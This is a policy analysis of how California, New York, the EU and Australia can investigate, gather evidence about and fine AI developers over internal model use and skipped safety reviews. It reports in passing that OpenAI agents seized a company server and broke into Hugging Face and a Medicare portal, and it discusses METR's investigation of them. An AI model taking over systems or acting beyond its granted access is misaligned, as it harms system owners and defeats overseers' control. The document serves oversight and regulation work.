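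OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the Act, which it had opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

California acted through its attorney general, Rob Bonta, and mainly under older law. He announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

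Bonta sued 47 days later. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, a company can give incomplete answers to a subpoena for weeks, and the attorney general then has to go to court to get more information.

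The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law but not SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state may not need SB 53, though. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, which could turn vague promises into precise duties. For example, a judge could require a named safety officer to approve every hacking test, and punish the company for contempt if it ran one without approval. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and only if the state won or the company agreed to settle.

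### The other official inquiries

At the end of September, a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an industry-wide probe into the dangers AI developers' technology may pose to consumers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls it the first official US enforcement action concerning rogue AI agents. Because the commission can demand answers from every large developer, it could find out whether OpenAI's failures were unusual. It would still need to show an unfair or deceptive practice. For a first offence, it usually obtains an order about future conduct and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

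Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, are also seeking information from OpenAI about the break-in. Their power to require answers depends on each state's law.

The US Senate has its own inquiry. Nobody is legally required to answer a letter from a single senator, but a committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, and the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Committees also claim that, unlike courts, they don't have to respect attorney-client privilege. The Senate cannot fine OpenAI for the break-in, but it can publish what it learns and propose new laws.

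In Australia, where an OpenAI model entered a Medicare statistics portal in June, a parliamentary committee on AI has finished its work. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee made 46 recommendations, including independent evaluation and clear deadlines for reporting incidents. The government had already announced on 10 November that it would introduce mandatory requirements, and it proposed a new AI safety regulator to enforce them. Neither the committee's recommendations nor the government's announcement has changed the law yet.

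Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and documents, and either house can fine a company up to A$25,000 for contempt. But the Parliamentary Privileges Act prevents courts from relying on what a witness told a committee. If an OpenAI executive admitted at a hearing that staff had ignored a warning, the government would need other evidence to prove it in court.

### What a lawsuit can uncover

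A member of the public can't sue for SB 53's penalties over a skipped review, but someone harmed by an incident may have a claim under other law. Hugging Face, for example, could consider suing for negligence or under federal and state computer intrusion laws. The intrusion laws usually require intent, and courts have not settled whose intent counts when an AI agent does something nobody asked for.

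California's Unfair Competition Law gives people who have lost money or property another way to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court allowed such a claim based on a federal banking law that gave customers no right to sue. A court might treat SB 53 differently, because the Act expressly lets only the attorney general seek its penalties. An ordinary skipped review also causes no outsider to lose money or property, so nobody could sue over it under the Unfair Competition Law.

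Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can demand evidence from the other, a process called discovery. Federal rules allow discovery of any relevant material that is not privileged, provided the burden is proportionate to the case, and California's rules are similarly broad. In the state's case, Bonta's lawyers could ask for the on-call staff's messages from 27 June, question the people who wrote them under oath and find out who approved the use of the research model.

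*Musk v. OpenAI* shows how much a lawsuit can reveal. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over its move away from its original non-profit structure. The case revealed private notes that the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2017, and testimony by its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, about a 52-page memo criticising Sam Altman, the chief executive. No routine filing with a regulator would have contained either. Others can then use the evidence. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, cited new evidence from a "high-profile lawsuit", probably Musk's, when it urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to look into OpenAI's non-profit assets.

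But Musk could obtain these documents only because they were relevant to his claims. A lawsuit about corporate structure does not entitle anyone to the review file for a coding agent. Disclosure was also slow. Brockman's notes were released about eight years after he wrote them.

Companies can withhold some evidence under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and under a related rule that protects material lawyers and their experts prepare for litigation. OpenAI says that outside lawyers and the experts assisting them, including the security company CrowdStrike, were central to its response, so it may claim protection for some of their work. These protections would not cover the underlying facts, such as a log entry. Capital One could not withhold its consultant's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even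 without the threat of a lawsuit.

METR's private report to OpenAI may be easier to obtain, since METR apparently worked as an independent investigator and not for the company's lawyers. The private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version.

Trade secrets are not exempt from discovery, but a judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see them, often to the lawyers and experts in the case. The public may then learn very little, and another regulator may have to request the same documents itself.

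A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must also stop deleting relevant records. In May 2025, in the copyright case *New York Times v. OpenAI*, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. Its duty to keep storing new logs ended that September, but the court later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Judges could similarly order a developer to stop routinely deleting agents' transcripts and then to hand over a sample.

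If a company loses records it should have kept, and nothing can replace them, a federal judge can order it to remedy the harm to the other side. The judge can impose severe sanctions, such as telling the jury to assume the records were unfavourable or deciding the case against the company, only if there is proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. OpenAI had every reason to expect lawsuits after 20 July, but a developer that has quietly skipped a review may have no reason to expect a lawsuit. It can then delete its access logs under an ordinary deletion policy without being sanctioned.

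### Investigating without blame

Lawsuits give a company good reason to say as little as possible. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents, tries to avoid this by keeping its search for causes separate from efforts to punish anyone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records, examine wreckage and question witnesses, but it can't fine anyone. It determines an accident's probable cause and recommends changes. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical experts to its investigations, but may not send their lawyers. Federal law prohibits the use of the board's own reports in lawsuits for damages, but litigants can usually use its investigators' factual reports. Victims can still sue, and the aviation regulator can impose penalties based on its own evidence.

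METR's work at OpenAI had a similar aim but no legal powers. Wijk and colleagues say they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the online forum LessWrong, demanded "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", by law if necessary for serious incidents.

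According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation would need, among other things, to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A public investigator would need the same access and a way to compel developers to provide it.

Australia's committee proposes a more limited separation, in which companies would have to tell certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity. Regulators could not use that information to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and penalise the company on other evidence. For example, if OpenAI had to report that its model had entered the Medicare portal, a regulator could not base a fine on the report but could build a case from the portal's records. Australia's Cyber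 Security Act 2024 already gives similar protection to companies that report ransomware payments.

Barring the use of incident reports as evidence against the company would probably produce earlier and franker reports, because engineers could describe what went wrong without creating evidence against their employer. This protection works best when someone outside the company also has evidence. When a company skips a review, all the evidence is inside the company, so enforcement depends heavily on whether a regulator may use the report to seek other evidence. For example, if the report says that an agent started training runs on 6 August, the regulator may or may not be allowed to demand the permission record for that date.

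In US criminal cases, prosecutors can't use compelled testimony, or evidence derived from it, against the witness. A similar rule for AI developers could let a company avoid any penalty for skipping a review by reporting it first. A narrower rule would suit internal use better. It would exclude the report itself from evidence but let regulators follow leads from it, and it would not protect a company that reported late or lied.

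### Before harm, or without it

None of these inquiries would have begun if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI. When a developer skips a required review and nobody is harmed, there is no victim to sue and no accident for senators to ask about or investigators to explain. The attorney general could still bring a case, but only if he learned of the breach.

The public may not see whether California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, responds to an alleged violation. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 over its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the allegation, and Bonta's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office may have looked into the claim privately, but an inquiry that other developers didn't know about would be unlikely to deter them.

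Enforcement after an incident also comes too late to protect the first victim. On 5 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of one of its servers, and SB 53 probably did not require it to tell anyone. If the Act had covered loss of control without injury, its 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An official at the Office of Emergency Services, which has no power under SB 53 to order a halt, would then have had three days to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests.

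## When the internal work is run abroad

Investigators' job is much easier when the company, its staff and its servers are all in one state. Suppose instead that a developer in San Francisco runs an unreleased model on chips in Abu Dhabi. A team in London directs the model and uses it to improve a product the company sells in Europe. The team also lets the model start training runs without the review the company promised in its frontier AI framework.

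California may have the authority to regulate this company but still struggle to get the evidence. If the company were foreign, the state might be unable to collect the fine even after getting the evidence.

### Which location each law depends on

A company can be based in one country while its staff, the chips it uses, the stored model weights, and the people who use the outputs are in others. The three main laws treat these five locations very differently.

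| Location | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's base | Not mentioned, but a Californian company is easy to sue in California | Does not decide coverage | Irrelevant for a company that supplies a model or system in the EU |
| Staff | Not mentioned | Count if they develop or operate the model in New York | Count if they use an AI system in the EU |
| Chips | Not mentioned | Probably count if the model runs in New York | Not mentioned |
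| Stored weights | The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, with no limit on location | Not mentioned in the clause on scope | Not mentioned |
| Outputs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though offering the model to New Yorkers counts | Count if people use an AI system's output in the EU |

The text of SB 53 in AGORA has no territorial clause, so the act's territorial limits come from other law. California courts presume that a state law applies only inside the state unless its wording, purpose or history suggests otherwise. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court rejected claims under the Unfair Competition Law for overtime that Oracle's employees had worked in other states. Oracle's decision not to pay them overtime, made at its California headquarters, was not enough for the law to apply.

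The developer could cite *Sullivan* and argue that it skipped the review in London. The attorney general would have a good reply, because SB 53 requires the company itself to comply with its framework, and a Californian company adopts and publishes that framework in California. Courts must also interpret the Act liberally. The state's position is stronger still if the company failed to send an internal-use summary, because that summary was due at an office in California.

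The US Constitution also limits how far a state can regulate business elsewhere, under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although most of the farms were in other states. The ruling helps California defend rules that reach internal use elsewhere, but the pork law regulated sales inside the state, and an unreleased model is not sold.

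A more practical way for a company to avoid SB 53 might be to use its definition of a developer as the "person" that trained the model or began its training. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, but the Act does not expressly make a parent company responsible for a model that its foreign subsidiary trained. If a London subsidiary trained the model, the parent could argue that it was not the developer. The state would then have to show that the parent had at least begun the training.

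The final text of New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that a company at least partly develops, deploys or operates in the state (New York State Senate). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could help the law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. The limit also excludes a model run in Abu Dhabi, unless it is partly developed, deployed or operated in New York. If one engineer in a New York office helped train the model, that might be enough to bring it under the law.

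The clause applies to each model separately. The same company would have to register in New York because of the models it sells there, but could leave the Abu Dhabi model out of its internal-use summaries. Its disclosure statement would not reveal the omission, because the Act requires the statement to list the company's New York offices but not where its models run.

Whether the EU AI Act applies depends mainly on where a company supplies or uses AI. Pistillo identifies several ways a company can be covered under Article 2(1). The Act applies to companies that supply AI in the Union, wherever they are based, and to organisations located in the Union that use AI systems. It also applies when the "output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

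The London team is outside the Union, so the Act could cover its use of the model only through the rule on output used in the Union. If the model writes code that goes into the European product, the developer's customers arguably use the model's output. If it only designs experiments that lead to a better product a year later, the connection is much weaker. The output rule also covers only AI systems, and it remains disputed whether the Act's duties on models apply to unreleased ones. The Commission would have a stronger legal basis for asking about the model behind the product on sale.

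SB 53 therefore probably covers the skipped review, but the RAISE Act probably does not. The EU AI Act may cover some of the model's work. Britain has no comparable law to govern the London team.

### What is known about computing sites abroad

The Abu Dhabi part of the example is realistic. In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre planned for Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Its partners include the Emirati technology company G42 and the American cloud provider Oracle (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says it will expand Stargate AI infrastructure project to the UAE*). The first 200 megawatts are almost finished, and the site is part of a five-gigawatt campus (El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*).

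OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). In November 2025, xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia with the state-backed company Humain.

Much less is known about what these sites will run. OpenAI said Stargate UAE could provide computing within a 2,000-mile radius, reaching up to half the world's population (Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE*). That suggests it will mostly serve customers, because closeness to users matters little for internal research. But the announced plans do not rule out internal use, which could take very little of the site's power. On the assumptions used earlier for computing records, 30,000 internal agents would need 1.7 to 13 megawatts, or roughly 1 to 7 per cent of the first phase.

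### Getting records from abroad

The simplest way to obtain a foreign record is to order the parent company to produce it. American courts generally require a company to produce documents it controls, wherever they are stored. If managers in San Francisco can open the London team's review file, California's attorney general can demand it with a subpoena addressed to the San Francisco office. The location of the chips hardly affects access to this file, which is the most important evidence of a skipped review.

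A developer's control is less certain over records that belong to someone else. The owner of the data centre may hold the power readings and the logs of who entered the building. If the developer's contract entitles it to copies, a court can probably order the developer to get them. Without such a right, the developer can truthfully say that the records are not its to hand over.

Testimony from employees abroad is harder to get than documents. In *Toyota Motor Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), a California appeal court held that a judge could not order Toyota employees who lived in Japan to come to California for questioning before trial. If the London engineers agreed, the attorney general's lawyers could question them in Britain. Otherwise, a California court could ask an English court to compel them to testify. English courts do this for foreign civil cases, but they reject broad requests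 for documents.

Some countries also restrict what companies can disclose to foreign authorities. A French law of 1968 restricts the disclosure of commercial and technical information for use in foreign proceedings, and China's Data Security Law requires official approval before a company gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court ruled that American judges could order disclosure despite the French law. Judges weigh how important and specific the request is, whether the information is available elsewhere, and which country's interests would suffer more.

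A court may be lenient with a company caught between two countries' laws. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge should not have dismissed a Swiss company's case for failing to produce bank records when the company had tried in good faith to produce them and Swiss law had prevented it. But the court distinguished companies that deliberately seek out such obstacles, so a developer that moved its review files to a country because of its secrecy laws could expect much less leniency.

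If the company does not cooperate, a government can use a mutual legal assistance treaty to ask another country's authorities to collect evidence, for example by searching an office. In 2013, a US presidential review group estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. These treaties mainly serve criminal investigations, and SB 53's penalty is civil, so California could rarely use one to investigate a skipped review.

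The CLOUD Act of 2018 offers a faster route to some records. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and it requires American communications and cloud companies to disclose customer data they control, wherever they store it, when they receive a valid order. If the developer rented its chips in Abu Dhabi from an American cloud company, that company might hold an independent record of the work. But the most useful orders require a criminal investigation. In a civil case, the attorney general could probably get only basic account records, such as session times and payments.

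The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to American providers in serious criminal cases. Britain and Australia have such agreements but may not use them to target American companies, so Australian police could not obtain OpenAI's own logs this way.

European officials can more easily get information about models sold in the EU. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a developer based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it before selling a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation and must give it to the AI Office on request. In the example, the AI Office could get documents about the European product this way, but not necessarily the London team's review file.

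### Collecting a fine

Collecting a fine from the Californian developer would be straightforward wherever its chips are, because it has bank accounts and other property in the United States.

Enforcement would be much harder if the developer were based in Abu Dhabi and had no American assets. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, so California might win its case and collect nothing. If the company had American customers, California could try to seize the money they owed it. The European Commission has more leverage over a foreign developer that sells in Europe, because it can both fine the company and restrict the sale of a model that breaks the EU AI Act.

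### Making the parent responsible

California could close the gap for foreign subsidiaries by putting the duty on the parent company. An amendment might read:

> A large frontier developer is responsible for applying its framework to every frontier model that it or a company it controls trains or uses, wherever the work takes place. It must keep a current copy of each model's permission records and review files in California. Its contracts for computing abroad must entitle it to the records of its own work.

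The words "wherever the work takes place" would largely overcome the presumption that state laws don't apply outside the state. Keeping copies of the records in California would also protect them against accidents and war. According to El Colombiano, Iranian drones attacked Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain soon after war broke out in the Gulf. A similar attack could destroy records that existed nowhere else.

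The amendment could be challenged as unconstitutional. Foreign privacy law might also restrict copies that contain employees' names, though the company could use staff codes instead in most of the records. The amendment would do little about a foreign parent with no business in the United States.

When foreign companies do want American business, Congress has threatened their access to the market to get past secrecy laws. China had long prevented the US audit regulator from inspecting the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress passed a law that would stop trading in those companies' shares if the regulator was shut out for three years in a row, a period it later cut to two. In 2022, China let the inspectors examine audit files in Hong Kong. California could not make a similar threat under SB 53, which gives it no power to stop a developer from selling its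 models.

### Conditions on chip exports

The US government also has leverage over sites in the Gulf because they depend on American chips. An older licensing requirement for chip sales to the UAE remained in place after the Trump administration abandoned a Biden-era rule in May 2025. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

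A future licence could require the data centre's operator to keep a list of large computing jobs for five years and show it to American officials. This would give investigators a record that the developer did not control. They could use it to confirm that the model in Abu Dhabi had started a training run, but not that anyone in London had reviewed the model first.

California cannot set these export conditions because export control is a federal matter. Federal law also generally keeps licensing information confidential. Under the rules in force in 2025, exporters needed no licence to send advanced AI chips to Britain or Australia. Export conditions are therefore most useful for checking what large sites in the Gulf are running, but much less useful for enforcing a company's promise to review its models.

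### Australia's proposal for offshore training

Australia depends on AI models developed abroad. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyberintelligence agency, told a parliamentary inquiry that the agency was learning of AI incidents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". She and other officials want developers to train models in Australia, partly to gain "access and influence" (Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'*).

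The inquiry's committee proposed requiring companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the directorate early access to them, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Training in Australia would also put the hardware and some of the staff within reach of Australian courts. But the review file might still be in San Francisco if managers there approved the work.

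In its final report, the committee wants evaluators to have employee-like access to developers. It also suggests that a company training its models abroad could satisfy the same rules by working with the international network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies (Piper Alderman). These institutes are mostly government bodies that test advanced models. An evaluator in California or London could then do the work, so an Australian evaluator would not have to travel.

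An embedded evaluator with a duty to report could get information to Australia much faster than a formal request between governments. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia what its security team had recorded. An evaluator who saw that record on the first day and had to pass it on within 72 hours would have cut the delay to three days at most.

The network does not yet have the powers this would take. Apart from the EU's AI Office, its members mostly rely on developers' consent. The UAE was not a founding member in 2024. Australia would need agreements on what foreign evaluators may pass on, and developers would have to accept those terms or be legally required to. The evaluators would also have to check compliance with Australian rules, which may differ from what their own governments want them to test.

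The Australian government could impose the legal duty. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the government's planned protections would apply to all frontier AI companies that "wish to operate in Australia". Under that wording, coverage depends on where a company does business, not where it trains its models, so a developer could not avoid the rules by keeping its chips abroad. The government has not yet published a draft law or defined "operate".

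Australia has also accepted a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" crime for companies that develop a model and do not take reasonable steps to stop it from causing harm (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Australian criminal law can already apply to conduct abroad if the harmful result occurs in Australia. A criminal offence would also let Australian investigators ask the United States for evidence under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty. But the offence would require harm, so it would not cover a team in London that skipped a review if no harm resulted.

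## Penalties and whether they deter

Even a fine that California can easily collect will deter a company only if it is large enough to change the company's decision. A large frontier developer that lets a coding agent start training runs without the review it promised may be fined at most $1 million, and only if the attorney general learns of the breach, sues and wins.

### The maximum fines

Under SB 53's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), a large developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or fails to comply with its own framework. The bill once allowed fines of up to $10 million, but legislators cut the maximum to $1 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB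 53* (2025).

New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Illinois chose the same lower limits (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and private individuals cannot sue under its law (Greenberg Traurig).

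| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, through a lawsuit | Counsel Stack |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general | Morrison Foerster |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general | Latham & Watkins |
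| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, which can also restrict a model's sale | Article 101 of the Act |

The maximum European fine rises with a company's turnover and is $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. The Commission can impose a fine of the same size on a developer that ignores a demand for information or refuses access to a model, so a company gains little by obstructing an investigation. SB 53 has no separate penalty for obstruction.

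The maximum fine of $1 million is very small for the leading developers. OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the figure near $70 billion, or $1 million about every seven and a half minutes. Neither figure is audited, and both project a recent rate of sales over a whole year. Revenue also isn't profit, and OpenAI spends heavily. But even at a tenth of the lower figure, OpenAI would take in $1 million in less than five hours.

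### When does a fine outweigh the gain?

The economist Gary Becker (1968) set out the standard way to judge a penalty in *Crime and Punishment*. A person or company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. To deter a breach, therefore:

chance of detection × chance of a sanction once detected × fine > gain from the breach

If officials detect one breach in ten and penalise half of those they detect, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $50,000 (0.10 × 0.50 × $1 million). To deter a breach worth $10 million to a developer, the fine would have to exceed $200 million ($10 million ÷ 0.05). These percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones.

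The amount a company saves by skipping a review varies widely. If a review would hold up five researchers for a week, and each costs the company $10,000 a week, skipping it saves $50,000. If it would leave 100,000 chips idle for two days, at $2 per chip per hour, skipping it saves $9.6 million. That is probably near the upper end, since the company could usually give the chips other work. SB 53 may therefore deter a company from skipping a minor review but not one that would delay its largest training run, where a missed danger could matter most.

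Better detection alone can't deter a breach that gains a company more than the fine takes away. Even if officials caught and penalised every breach, a company that gained $10 million from one and paid a single $1 million fine would still be $9 million better off.

The European maximum could deter the same breach, since a $600 million fine has an expected cost of $30 million at a 5 per cent chance of a sanction. But the Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and keep the fine proportionate, so it would be very unlikely to impose the maximum for one skipped review. Even the $200 million needed in the example is 1 per cent of a $20 billion turnover, about the same share of yearly revenue as Meta's record €1.2 billion privacy fine in 2023, which was for years of unlawful data transfers. The dispute over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models further lowers the chance of a sanction.

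SB 1047, which California's legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped the fine for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. A 29-day training run on 100,000 chips costs about $139 million at $2 per chip per hour, so the maximum fine would have been about $14 million. That is much more than SB 53 allows, but it would deter a violation worth $10 million to the developer only if the chance of being caught and fined exceeded 72 per cent.

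### What counts as one violation?

SB 53 limits the penalty for each violation, but the penalty clause does not explain how to count violations. Suppose the coding agent had its permission for 30 days before anyone reviewed it, and started 40 training runs in that time. The table shows how much the count could matter, again assuming a 5 per cent chance of a sanction.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum fine | Expected fine |
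|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to grant permission early | 1 | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Each day without a review | 30 | $30 million | $1.5 million |
| Each training run | 40 | $40 million | $2 million |

The company would argue for one violation, because it made one decision and broke one promise. It could also point out that California's legislature made each day count separately for companies that keep breaching a court order against unfair competition, but not here. The state has a better argument for counting each agent, if the framework promised a review of "every new coding agent". A false statement about the reviews would probably be a further violation, because the penalty clause lists it separately.

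A related question in New York and Illinois is which violations count as later ones and so carry the higher limit. For ten violations found in a developer's first case, the maximum total penalty would be $28 million if the higher limit applied from the second violation onwards, and $10 million if it applied only after an earlier judgment.

Under older laws, small fines have added up to very large penalties when courts counted many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, although the laws involved allowed no more than $2,500 per violation. The trial judge had counted about 275,000 misleading communications at $1,250 each, and the appeal court removed some communications from that count.

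Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI. If the judge counted only the 80 or so times OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents, the maximum would be about $200,000. If the judge counted every misleading statement that reached a Californian, the total could be enormous, but the constitutional ban on excessive fines would then limit it. In a 2005 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, the California Supreme Court told judges to consider how blameworthy the company is, how the fine compares with the harm and whether the company can pay.

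This way of counting would do little against an ordinary skipped review. Johnson & Johnson sent its brochures to thousands of people, but a developer that quietly skips a review may have misled nobody outside the company.

### Is certainty more important than severity?

*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime, found much stronger evidence that the likelihood of being caught deters people than that longer prison sentences do. This seems to conflict with Becker's formula, in which doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine.

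These findings only partly apply to companies. Much of the research concerns ordinary crime, which people may commit on impulse, whereas a developer has lawyers who can estimate the likely cost of a breach. But the manager who skips a review doesn't pay the fine. She may worry much more about an official asking for the review file next month than about a penalty that shareholders might pay in three years.

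Research on companies also supports regular checks, though it does not show that fines are useless. *What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, combined the results of many studies of corporate crime. It found the clearest effects where regulators used several measures together, including consistent inspections, and little evidence that a new law alone deterred companies.

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. They found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because they now expected the regulator to act. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

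California's first penalty under SB 53 could likewise deter the other large frontier developers, since there are only a few and all of them would hear about it. But the mills regularly reported measurements of their pollution, which gave regulators evidence of violations. A developer that skips reviews may send the state nothing that reveals it, so a fine against one company might not convince the others that officials would catch them too.

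Higher fines could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, it has an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody is punished for uncovering a problem. That would give governments better information about risks, but officials could not use an anonymous report to penalise a particular developer. Internal-use rules would work better with a fixed duty to assess each model, a lower fine for companies that admit a missed assessment and a much higher one for those that conceal it.

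### Sanctions that could reach an unsold model

Many business sanctions work by reducing sales, so they are poorly suited to a model that only the developer's employees use. A court order can apply to such a model directly. In its lawsuit, California is asking a judge to order OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a company that intentionally breaches such an order can be fined up to $6,000 a day, or about $2.2 million a year. The threat of jail for contempt of court may deter executives more than the fine.

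California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state is challenging, the Associated Press reports. In theory this is a good deterrent, because it removes the gain. But an unreleased model earns nothing directly, so the court would have to estimate its contribution to later products. That would be very difficult if thousands of people and several other models had contributed too.

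Regulators have sometimes gone further and required companies to delete models. In 2021 a Federal Trade Commission settlement required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. Deleting a frontier model that cost $139 million to train would be excessive for one late review. An order to suspend the agent's permission until the review was complete would cost less and correct the breach.

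Governments can also block access to a model. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) mentions a federal suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. For a model on sale, losing customers can cost far more than any fine under the state laws. A ban on outside access has no direct effect on a model that was never available to outsiders. Such a ban could still work indirectly if developers had to show, before selling a new model, that they had reviewed the internal agents that helped build it. None of the three state laws requires this.

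Bad publicity can hurt a company whether or not the model is on sale, but the effect depends on who was harmed. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin 2008) estimated that companies caught misrepresenting their finances lost over seven times as much from damage to their reputation as from legal penalties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly 2005) found that in pollution cases, companies' market value fell by about the size of the legal penalties, which left little sign of reputational loss. Financial misrepresentation deceived investors, who might reasonably distrust the company afterwards, whereas pollution mostly harmed other people. A skipped review looks more like pollution, because customers may not care about it unless they think it makes the product less safe.

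Personal liability would put some of the penalty on the people who make the decisions. SB 53's penalties apply only to companies. In a case about ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General is trying to hold Sam Altman personally liable for what the complaint calls "reckless and willful conduct". Florida is relying on its consumer protection law, which would be harder to apply to a model that consumers never used.

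Food safety law offers a stricter model. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning to others. The government had to show only that he had the authority to prevent the violation and had failed to do so. His fines came to only $250, but a criminal conviction can damage a career. A similar rule for AI would give a head of safety good reason to check that reviews took place. It might also discourage capable people from taking the job.

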